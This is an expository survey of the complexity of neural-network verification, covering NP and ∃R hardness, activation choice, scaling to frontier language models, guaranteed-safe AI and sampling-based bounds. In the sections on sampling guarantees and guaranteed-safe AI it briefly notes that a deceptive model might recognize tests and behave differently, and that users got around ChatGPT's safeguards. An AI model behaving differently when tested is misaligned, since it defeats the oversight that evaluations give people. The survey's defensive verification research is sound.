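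To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one can hide a logic puzzle inside a network. In 3-SAT, the puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns each variable into an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and computes two numbers from it:

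A = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1),  B = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z).

A is 1 when z = 1 and falls to 0 at z = ½, where it stays for all smaller z. B is 1 when z = 0 and falls to 0 at z = ½, where it stays for all larger z, so A and B are never both positive. Each clause adds three of these values, using A for a plain variable and B for a negated one, and caps the sum s at 1 with ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output is the total of these capped sums over all clauses.

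If every input is 0 or 1, the output counts the satisfied clauses. Rounding any other input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The output therefore stays below m − ½ for every input exactly when no assignment satisfies all m clauses. A fast complete verifier could thus solve 3-SAT quickly. For n variables, the network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons.

The kink at ½ is essential because without it every puzzle would appear to have a solution. If the network used z and 1 − z in place of A and B, setting every input to ½ would give each clause a sum of 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1.

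Restricting the network's shape does very little to reduce worst-case hardness. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixes flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness and shows that the problem remains hard even when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

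Narrow networks are hard too. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved NP-completeness for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. They store a whole list of truth values in the base-4 digits of that input, writing 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125.

The layers then extract the digits one by one. The code uses the digits 1 and 3 because they leave a gap between the two cases in which the output can change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output can't jump. Most inputs are not valid codes, so part of the network computes an error that is zero only near valid codes. With one neuron per layer, the problem is easy, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows.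 Whether the problem is easy at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

### Polynomials, exponentials and exact ties

The class ∃R contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. One reason is that a solution may have no short description as a fraction or decimal. For example, the only solutions of t² = 2 are the irrational numbers √2 and −√2.

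Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, proved that exact verification is ∃R-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. With squares, this is because a network can compute products as differences of squares, and can then build any polynomial from sums and products. A further layer of squares can combine a system of polynomial equations into one output, the sum of their squared errors, which is 0 exactly when every equation holds. The verifier must then distinguish 0 from a positive number that may be extremely small. This is a worst-case result, so special cases can still be easy, such as a network with one layer of squares whose inputs lie in a ball.

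The same paper proves ∃R-hardness, meaning at least this much difficulty, for the exponential function and several S-shaped functions. For some smooth networks, it isn't even clear that an algorithm exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* considers networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(1 + ReLU(t)). Verifying them is equivalent to a problem that Tarski posed in the 1950s and that is still open: whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logarithm shows how products enter, because for positive x, y and w,

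ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) = ln(1 + w)

holds exactly when (1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + w.

For networks that use only the sigmoid, *Verisig* (2018) shows that a verification algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Bollig translates ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide every statement, so verifying them doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

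### What a small tolerance changes

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) showed that most of these differences disappear if the verifier may be slightly imprecise. Suppose an output of 5 or more is a violation and the tolerance is 0.01. The verifier must report a violation if some output reaches 4.99, and must report safety if every output stays below 4.98. If the largest output lies in between, either answer is acceptable.

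With such a tolerance, verification is NP-complete for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU and essentially every other common smooth activation, even with only six neurons per layer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* had already cited a similar result without the limit on width.

The problem is in NP because an approximate counterexample is now enough. If each of 50 layers can multiply an error by at most 10, about 50 extra decimal digits keep the final error small. The problem is also NP-hard because smooth networks can approximate ReLU networks. For example, GELU(kt)/k differs from ReLU(t) by at most 0.17/k, so a GELU network with suitably scaled weights can approximate the 3-SAT network as closely as necessary.

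Exact verification is therefore harder for these smooth functions because of outputs that lie on the limit or extremely close to it. This matters little in practice, because a proof about a deployed network needs some margin for rounding errors anyway. ReLU still has the advantage that branch and bound is certain to finish even when the margin is zero.

NP-complete problems also vary greatly in practical difficulty. The ACAS Xu problems that take seconds and the CIFAR-100 problems that no tool has solved belong to the same class. The theorem doesn't imply that tanh and ReLU networks of the same size take equally long to verify.

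| Activation | Exact verification | With a small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh | NP-hard; an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true | NP-complete |
| Arctan | ∃R-hard | NP-complete |
| Nonlinear polynomials | ∃R-complete | outside the theorem |
| Softmax attention | not classified by these papers | outside the theorem |

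The theorem does not cover polynomials because it assumes a non-polynomial activation. The argument about digits also fails for them, since repeated squaring can make numbers grow far too fast. Squaring 10 fifty times gives a number with about 10^15 digits.

In exact arithmetic, repeated squaring produces very long numbers even when the values stay small. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, then 0.6561, and the number of decimal places doubles each time, passing a billion after 30 squarings. In a ReLU network, each layer adds only about as many digits as its weights contain. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that computing a chosen bit of a gradient in a deep polynomial network is #P-hard, a level of difficulty that researchers believe exceeds NP, even when every value inside the network is bounded. With piecewise linear activations, computing the exact gradient takes polynomial time.

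These theorems concern training rather than verification, but a verifier that used exact fractions would have to work with the same long numbers. Rounding keeps the numbers short but introduces an error that a sound verifier has to bound.

### Noise in the weights

The hardness proofs use specially built networks, so a little random noise might make the hard cases disappear. In linear programming, for example, the simplex method can take exponentially long on contrived problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers.

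Adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact ReLU verification easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. If a complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every such network, fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most researchers consider impossible.

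The proof uses 3-SAT formulas in which either all the clauses can be satisfied at once or at most 90% can. With m clauses, the network's maximum is at least m/60 (about 0.017m) above or below the limit. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, so it almost never changes the answer. Soltanalian still chooses the original network to be difficult to verify, and the theorem doesn't show how hard trained networks usually are to verify.

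A different problem arises when the weights are uncertain, for example because analog hardware stores them imprecisely. The verifier then has to cover every possible set of weights. In September 2026, Wurm showed that this makes verification ∃R-complete even for purely linear networks, although it is in P when the weights are fixed. Two linear layers compute w2·w1·x, which multiplies two unknowns if both weights are uncertain. The result holds even when each weight can vary only within a tiny interval. In the proof, one stored weight can appear in two places, as in convolutional layers. The case in which every weight appears only once is open.

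*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists neural network training as ∃R-complete even for ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. The difficulty in both problems comes from products of unknown weights and activations, which changing the activation function would not remove.

### The families side by side

The table compares what verifiers can do with each kind of network. The last column gives the true maximum of the two-neuron network on the box, followed by bounds computed without splitting. The bilinear entry is for the variant that multiplies x1 + x2 by x1 − x2.

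| Network | Exact method | Main relaxation | Error when all ranges halve | Large example | Main obstacle | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | MILP; branch and bound | tuned lines with cuts; SDP on small networks | halves; a split at 0 removes it | VGG16, 138 million parameters | unstable neurons | 2; lines 3, SDP 2.414 |
| Smooth | none in general | tuned chords and tangents | falls to about a quarter if the ranges are narrow | MNIST, four layers of 1,024 neurons | wide ranges; no final exact case | tanh 1.523; lines 1.523. GELU 1.954; lines 2.909 |
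| Polynomial | eigenvalues for one layer of squares on a ball | convex lower bound on the whole margin | falls to about a quarter | degree 4, 27,648 inputs | degree grows with depth | squares 4; lines 8, eigenvalues 4 |
| Bilinear | eigenvalues for one layer on a ball | planes around each product | falls to a quarter | no published robustness proof found | products compound with depth | 1; planes 4, eigenvectors 1 |
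| Softmax attention | for the softmax step alone | planes for products, bounds for softmax | falls to about a quarter | TinyBERT, one word's embedding varying | products and normalization in every block | no equivalent |
| Limited sensitivity | none needed for a certificate | margin divided by Lipschitz constant | halves | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | lower accuracy, small radii | ReLU 2; Lipschitz bound 2.83 |

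The examples differ in what was proved. LipNeXt's certificates cover small ℓ2 balls around ImageNet images, while some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. For the polynomial network with 27,648 inputs, the verifier proved robustness for just 4.8% of the images.

### What drives the cost in practice

Wider input ranges leave a larger gap between a function and its linear bounds. The table gives the largest possible gap for the tightest linear bounds. For a product, both factors have ranges of the given width.

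| Width of the range | ReLU | Tanh | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 | 4 |

Tanh has the smallest worst-case gap at all three widths. ReLU has the largest at width 0.1, and the product has the largest at width 4. But these gaps alone don't determine which network is easiest to bound, because the ranges differ between networks and stable ReLU neurons add no error.

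Bounds get looser with depth because each layer passes its excess width on to the next. If every layer makes the bounds 1.5 times too wide, ten layers make them about 58 times too wide. In the four-block transformer, polynomial bounds certified a few attention patterns in the third block but none in the fourth.

Bournez and colleagues also conclude from their theorems that verification gets harder with depth, or with the number of times a network runs on its own output (as a controller in a feedback loop does), rather than with width. At width 4, the problem is NP-complete for a modest number of steps and undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. But this comparison holds the number of inputs fixed. With many inputs, the problem is NP-hard even for a single wide layer.

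**Input dimension.** For a network with one hidden layer, the maximum over a box lies at a point where as many boundaries meet as there are inputs. The boundaries are the sides of the box and the places where a neuron switches. In one experiment with three inputs and 32 neurons, Soltanalian could check all 8,436 candidate points. With 1,000 neurons, there would be about 169 million candidates for three inputs and 3 × 10^23 for ten.

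The competition results fit this pattern. Networks with only two inputs were easy to verify, even those with as many as 67 million parameters, while much smaller CIFAR-100 networks, with 3,072 inputs, were not. Splitting the input ranges also works much better with few inputs. For example, an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving the range of each produces only 32 boxes.

The clearest evidence that training affects verifiability comes from AD-CERT. Its networks were provably robust on many images, while their teachers, with the same architecture and activation, were not provably robust on any image tested. Complexity theory partly explains this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* identifies the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the hardness, and for a particular input set only the unstable ones matter. Each neuron that training stabilizes halves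 the maximum number of sign combinations, although the problem's complexity class stays the same.

On the paired tanh and sigmoid networks for MNIST, the choice of verifier mattered far more than the choice of function, but tanh and sigmoid are rescaled versions of each other. The six smooth functions in the SLiR tests differed much more, yet the one that ranked first on MNIST ranked last on CIFAR-10. An activation's effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the weights learned with it.

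*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for almost any practical activation and any continuous function, some network approximates the function and has nearly exact interval bounds. So hardly any practical activation rules out easy proofs, but finding a network that has them can be hard. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that converting an arbitrary network into one that intervals can verify is NP-hard.

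Changing the whole neuron can matter more than changing only its activation function. SortNet, whose layers limit sensitivity by construction, had higher verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255 than any of the ReLU networks compared with it.

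## Could architecture make guarantees for frontier models realistic

SortNet and most other networks with useful certificates classify images. A guarantee about a frontier language model would need a tight bound, a property worth proving and a mathematical description of the inputs it covers. A different nonlinearity can tighten the bound, but it does little to help researchers choose the property or describe the inputs.

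### The distance in size

The developers of the strongest models don't publish their architectures, so a comparison has to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) both accept about 131,000 tokens of text. The table compares them with three networks that researchers have tried to verify. "Input numbers" are the pixel values or embedding entries that enter the network.

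| Network | Parameters | Layers or blocks | Input numbers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP vision transformer | 75 thousand | 2 | 3,072 | proofs for small boxes |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 16 | 150,528 | proofs, some for one changed pixel |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 6,144 (8 tokens) | estimates for tiny embedding changes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 2.1 billion | none known |
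| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 61 | 940 million | none known |

Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGG16, but it exceeds GPT-2 small by a far larger factor in the number of attention scores to verify. GPT-2 small computes 5,184 scores for an eight-token input, while Llama 3.1 405B computes about 1.4 × 10^14 with a full context. Each score is a sum of 128 products that a verifier has to bound.

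Memory is also a limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed CROWN bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion weights, using 26.8 GB of memory on one graphics processor or 13.5 GB on each of two. The network had a single hidden layer, and the run tested only memory use. Branch and bound needs much more memory relative to the size of the network. On an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 GB, because every branch needs its own slopes for every neuron.

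CROWN also computes a coefficient for each pair of a neuron and an input value. In one late block of Llama 3.1 405B, the feed-forward layer has 53,248 neurons per token. CROWN would need 56 billion coefficients for that layer with eight tokens of input, and up to 1.5 × 10^19 with a full context.

Faster hardware would speed up the computation but would not tighten the bounds, whose looseness multiplies with depth. Suppose the final bounds may be at most ten times too wide, and every block widens them by the same unnecessary factor. Each block can then make the bounds at most 21% wider than necessary in a model with 12 blocks, but only 1.8% wider in a model with 126.

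### What a new nonlinearity would cost and gain

Llama 3.1 and Kimi K2 both use SwiGLU, softmax attention and RMS normalization. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B uses squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU. Squared ReLU is difficult for a verifier because it has a separate case for negative inputs, as ReLU does, and is still curved for positive inputs after a split at zero.

Kimi K2's router is another nonlinear step. In almost every block, it sends each token to eight of 384 small feed-forward networks, called experts, which allows about 10^16 selections. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump, even if the experts were bilinear.

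A developer could replace SwiGLU with bilinear layers and softmax attention with polynomial attention. In the 500-million-parameter trial, a model with both changes needed about 4% more data. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so an extra 4% would be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Nobody knows whether the increase would stay at 4% in a model that large.

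Converting an existing model might require less computation than training a new one. The TinyLlama experiment replaced SwiGLU using one six-thousandth as much data as the original training, though a small gap in loss remained. The same fraction of Llama 3.1 405B's training data would be about 2.6 billion tokens. The developer would also have to rewrite software optimized for the old layers and repeat the model's safety tests, since conversion may change its behavior.

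In return, the verifier would have one fewer function to approximate in each feed-forward neuron. It would still have to handle the products of queries and keys, the normalization and the depth. Writing out the whole model as a polynomial would be hopeless, because even without normalization its degree would be about 10^98 after 126 blocks.

Advocates of interpretable architectures hope to find enough structure in the weights for a proof to follow the model's algorithm without checking most cases. Compact proofs did this for transformers with one attention head, and bilinear layers should make such structure easier to find. The approach would fail if a large part of a frontier model's behavior depends on weights without a simple pattern. Such weights already weakened the shortest proofs for tiny models.

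Limiting the Lipschitz constant is a more drastic change. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a global limit weakens the selective attention that makes transformers capable, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify the loss. Consistent with this, the language model with the smallest enforced bound was much less accurate on internet text than an ordinary transformer.

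### Stating the property

Most transformer verifiers prove that small changes to the embeddings leave the answer unchanged. A model that always gives the same false answer would pass this test. Robustness is useful when the original answer is known to be right, but it doesn't show that a model is honest or harmless.

A proof of harmlessness requires a mathematical definition of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) leaves the definition to an "oracle" that labels each text harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human judge.

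If the oracle is a classifier, a verifier could treat the model and the classifier as one large network. VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark is a small existing example, in which one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network evaluates the picture. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the contest's specification language that can express properties of several networks at once.

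A proof of this kind would depend on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses some harmful text, the proof does not rule that text out. If it wrongly flags a harmless text that the model can produce, the property is false and no proof exists. A trained classifier is likely to make both kinds of mistake somewhere among the enormous number of possible texts.

Honesty is harder to define, because it depends on the facts and on what the model has learned about them. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer. No choice of activation function helps with either of these problems.

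### Describing the inputs

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the number of texts that fill its context window has about 670,000 digits. A verifier that only runs the model and checks its answers would have to try every text in the worst case, because any one it skipped might be the only one that causes harm.

A verifier that reads the weights can cover a huge set of inputs at once, as CROWN does with a box of images, but only if the set has a simple description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* suggests regular languages, which are sets of texts that match a fixed pattern. An example would be all requests for the balance of an account with an eight-digit number. The set of everything a user might type is also simple to describe, but it includes every attempt to trick the model. An agent that browses the web also reads text that strangers wrote to trick it.

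Generating text also makes verification harder, because a language model feeds each token it generates back into its input. If the bounds leave just two possible tokens at each step, a 500-token answer has 2^500 possible versions.

Architecture can help a little. The recurrent models with a fixed-size state allowed proofs about texts of unlimited length because they replaced attention and limited the model's memory. Changing SwiGLU to another function would not make such proofs possible.

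### Verifying the system around the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and anyone can audit this guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

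They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a capable AI proposes actions and a simpler backup controller can take over, so the verifier doesn't have to examine the AI's weights. Suppose a tank must stay below 100 degrees. The backup can always keep it below 100 if it takes over at 90 or below, and no available action heats the tank by more than 3 degrees per step. At 85 degrees, the system can safely carry out any action the AI proposes, because the tank will reach at most 88. At 88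 degrees, the backup takes over, because another action could heat the tank to 91. The proof depends on the tank and the backup, so the AI could have a trillion parameters and any nonlinearity.

The choice of nonlinearity matters again when a small network is part of the proof. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, and if that number keeps falling as the system moves, the system must settle down. For a system that halves x at every step, x² works, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. For complicated systems, researchers can train a network to be the Lyapunov function and then verify it. One VNN-COMP benchmark of this type has only 275 parameters and six inputs, which current tools can handle easily.

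The largest public effort along these lines is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to train specialized AI systems to use its verification tools. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped this plan because general-purpose models were likely to gain the same abilities anyway.

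The programme moved the £18 million for that work into its mathematical tools. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In a May 2026 plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, judges that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control.

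### Critics and replies

Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, but their proof covered bugs in the code, not the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

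*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is sound. Like a relaxation, it can include impossible outcomes and still support a proof. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, one could check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair could let the virus in. This test is imprecise because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but any virus that passed would be unable to infect people. The post acknowledges that its wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell.

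Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities, so the approach needs only a measurable limit on the risk. The reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but the limit still depends on the world model.

Another objection is that a user can't tell whether a proof belongs to the model at the other end of an internet connection. The proposed solution is cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could tie a proof to a particular system without requiring anyone to trust the developer.

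The two sides disagree less about chatbots. The response concedes that guaranteed-safe AI isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other fields where the science is well understood. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

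*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) shows that unsafe actions can get through even when the proofs are valid. Its system lets a language model propose actions on computer files and carries out only those that meet formally checked conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions injected in the test, below the target of 95% but above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no harmless actions. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not cover them, so a better proof method would not have stopped them.

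### Guarantees from random samples

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so depth and nonlinearity don't matter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made it practical for large image classifiers in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often.

Suppose the network chooses the winning class with probability p. If the input moves by a distance r, this probability can't fall below

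Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. This holds for any classifier, because moving the center of the noise can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. The result stays above ½, and the answer stays the same, as long as

r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16.

The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is above 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. Even this perfect result certifies a radius of only 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognize.

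On ImageNet, smoothed networks from 2019 had a certified accuracy of 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the LipNeXt model trained for that radius. But each smoothing certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network and, like other ℓ2 certificates, covers only very small boxes.

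For language models, sampling can also estimate how often one prompt leads to harmful answers. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the standard upper limit on the probability of harm, which Nazeri and colleagues use, is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 harmless answers, the limit is 0.53%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 5.3 million harmless answers, and the result would still cover only that prompt.

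Nazeri and colleagues also compute guaranteed lower limits on the chance of harm. Their program searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the model gives them. If the model would choose three harmful words in a row with probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the chance of harm is at least 0.001. They assume that a harmful beginning makes the whole answer harmful, so the search can stop there. Such a result can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

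Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a guarantee based on sampling holds only if the tests resemble real use, and that a deceptive model might recognize a test and behave differently.

### Certificates for transformer blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for individual blocks of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. These models are much larger than the transformers in VNN-COMP, but the certificates are a different kind of evidence.

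BlockCert copies a block's weights into a simpler program, runs both versions on a set of prompts and records how much their outputs differ. Another program can repeat the test and use cryptographic hashes to confirm that the files haven't changed. The certificate covers only the prompts tested, and one GPT-2 experiment used just two. The copy also has the same weights and architecture as the original, so it doesn't simplify the model.

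Andric also proved a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The theorem bounds the total error in the same way as the crosscoder bound, by multiplying each block's error by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks and adding the results. For 22 blocks with errors of 0.01, the total is at most 0.22 if every constant is 1, and at most about 42,000 if every constant is 2.

The theorem requires error limits for every input, while the experiments measured errors only on the chosen prompts. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as empirical evidence. Their practical contribution is to tie a set of measurements to an exact version of a model.

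### What AI-written proofs change

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points to rapid progress on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, where AI systems went from solving 26% of the problems to 63% in a year. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs of major open theorems. These proofs confirm Dickson's expectation that AI would help with proving, but they don't resolve whether it will soon help much with world models and specifications, which Dickson doubted.

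AI can greatly reduce the work of finding proofs and writing verifiers. Claude Code, for example, wrote the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026. But a proof has a minimum length that better search can't reduce.

Some famous theorems have short proofs that are very hard to find, but a trained network may have no short proof, because its behavior can depend on billions of numbers with no simple pattern. A computer can still process all of those numbers. Even a few hundred operations for each weight of Llama 3.1 405B would come to about 10^14, which a graphics processor can do quickly. Verification becomes impractical when the number of cases to check doubles with every additional neuron.

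Proving properties of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so some true properties probably have no short proof. If every true property had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Properties of trained networks may still have shorter proofs than the worst case.

A better idea can also make a proof much shorter. Resolution, a basic method of automated logic, needs exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes, while a counting argument takes a few lines. Similarly, two well-chosen inequalities were enough to prove the exact limit for the two-neuron ReLU network without splitting. AI systems might find similar shortcuts for larger networks, or train networks that come with short proofs.

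In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark suggests replacing the network with a program that can be verified. In a toy example, an automated system studied a network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote a Python program to do the same task. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Such a proof doesn't depend on the network's size or nonlinearity, but it covers only the program. The method also needs a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for addition but not for open-ended conversation.

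Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The ARIA programme therefore also funds tools that help people write and check those specifications.
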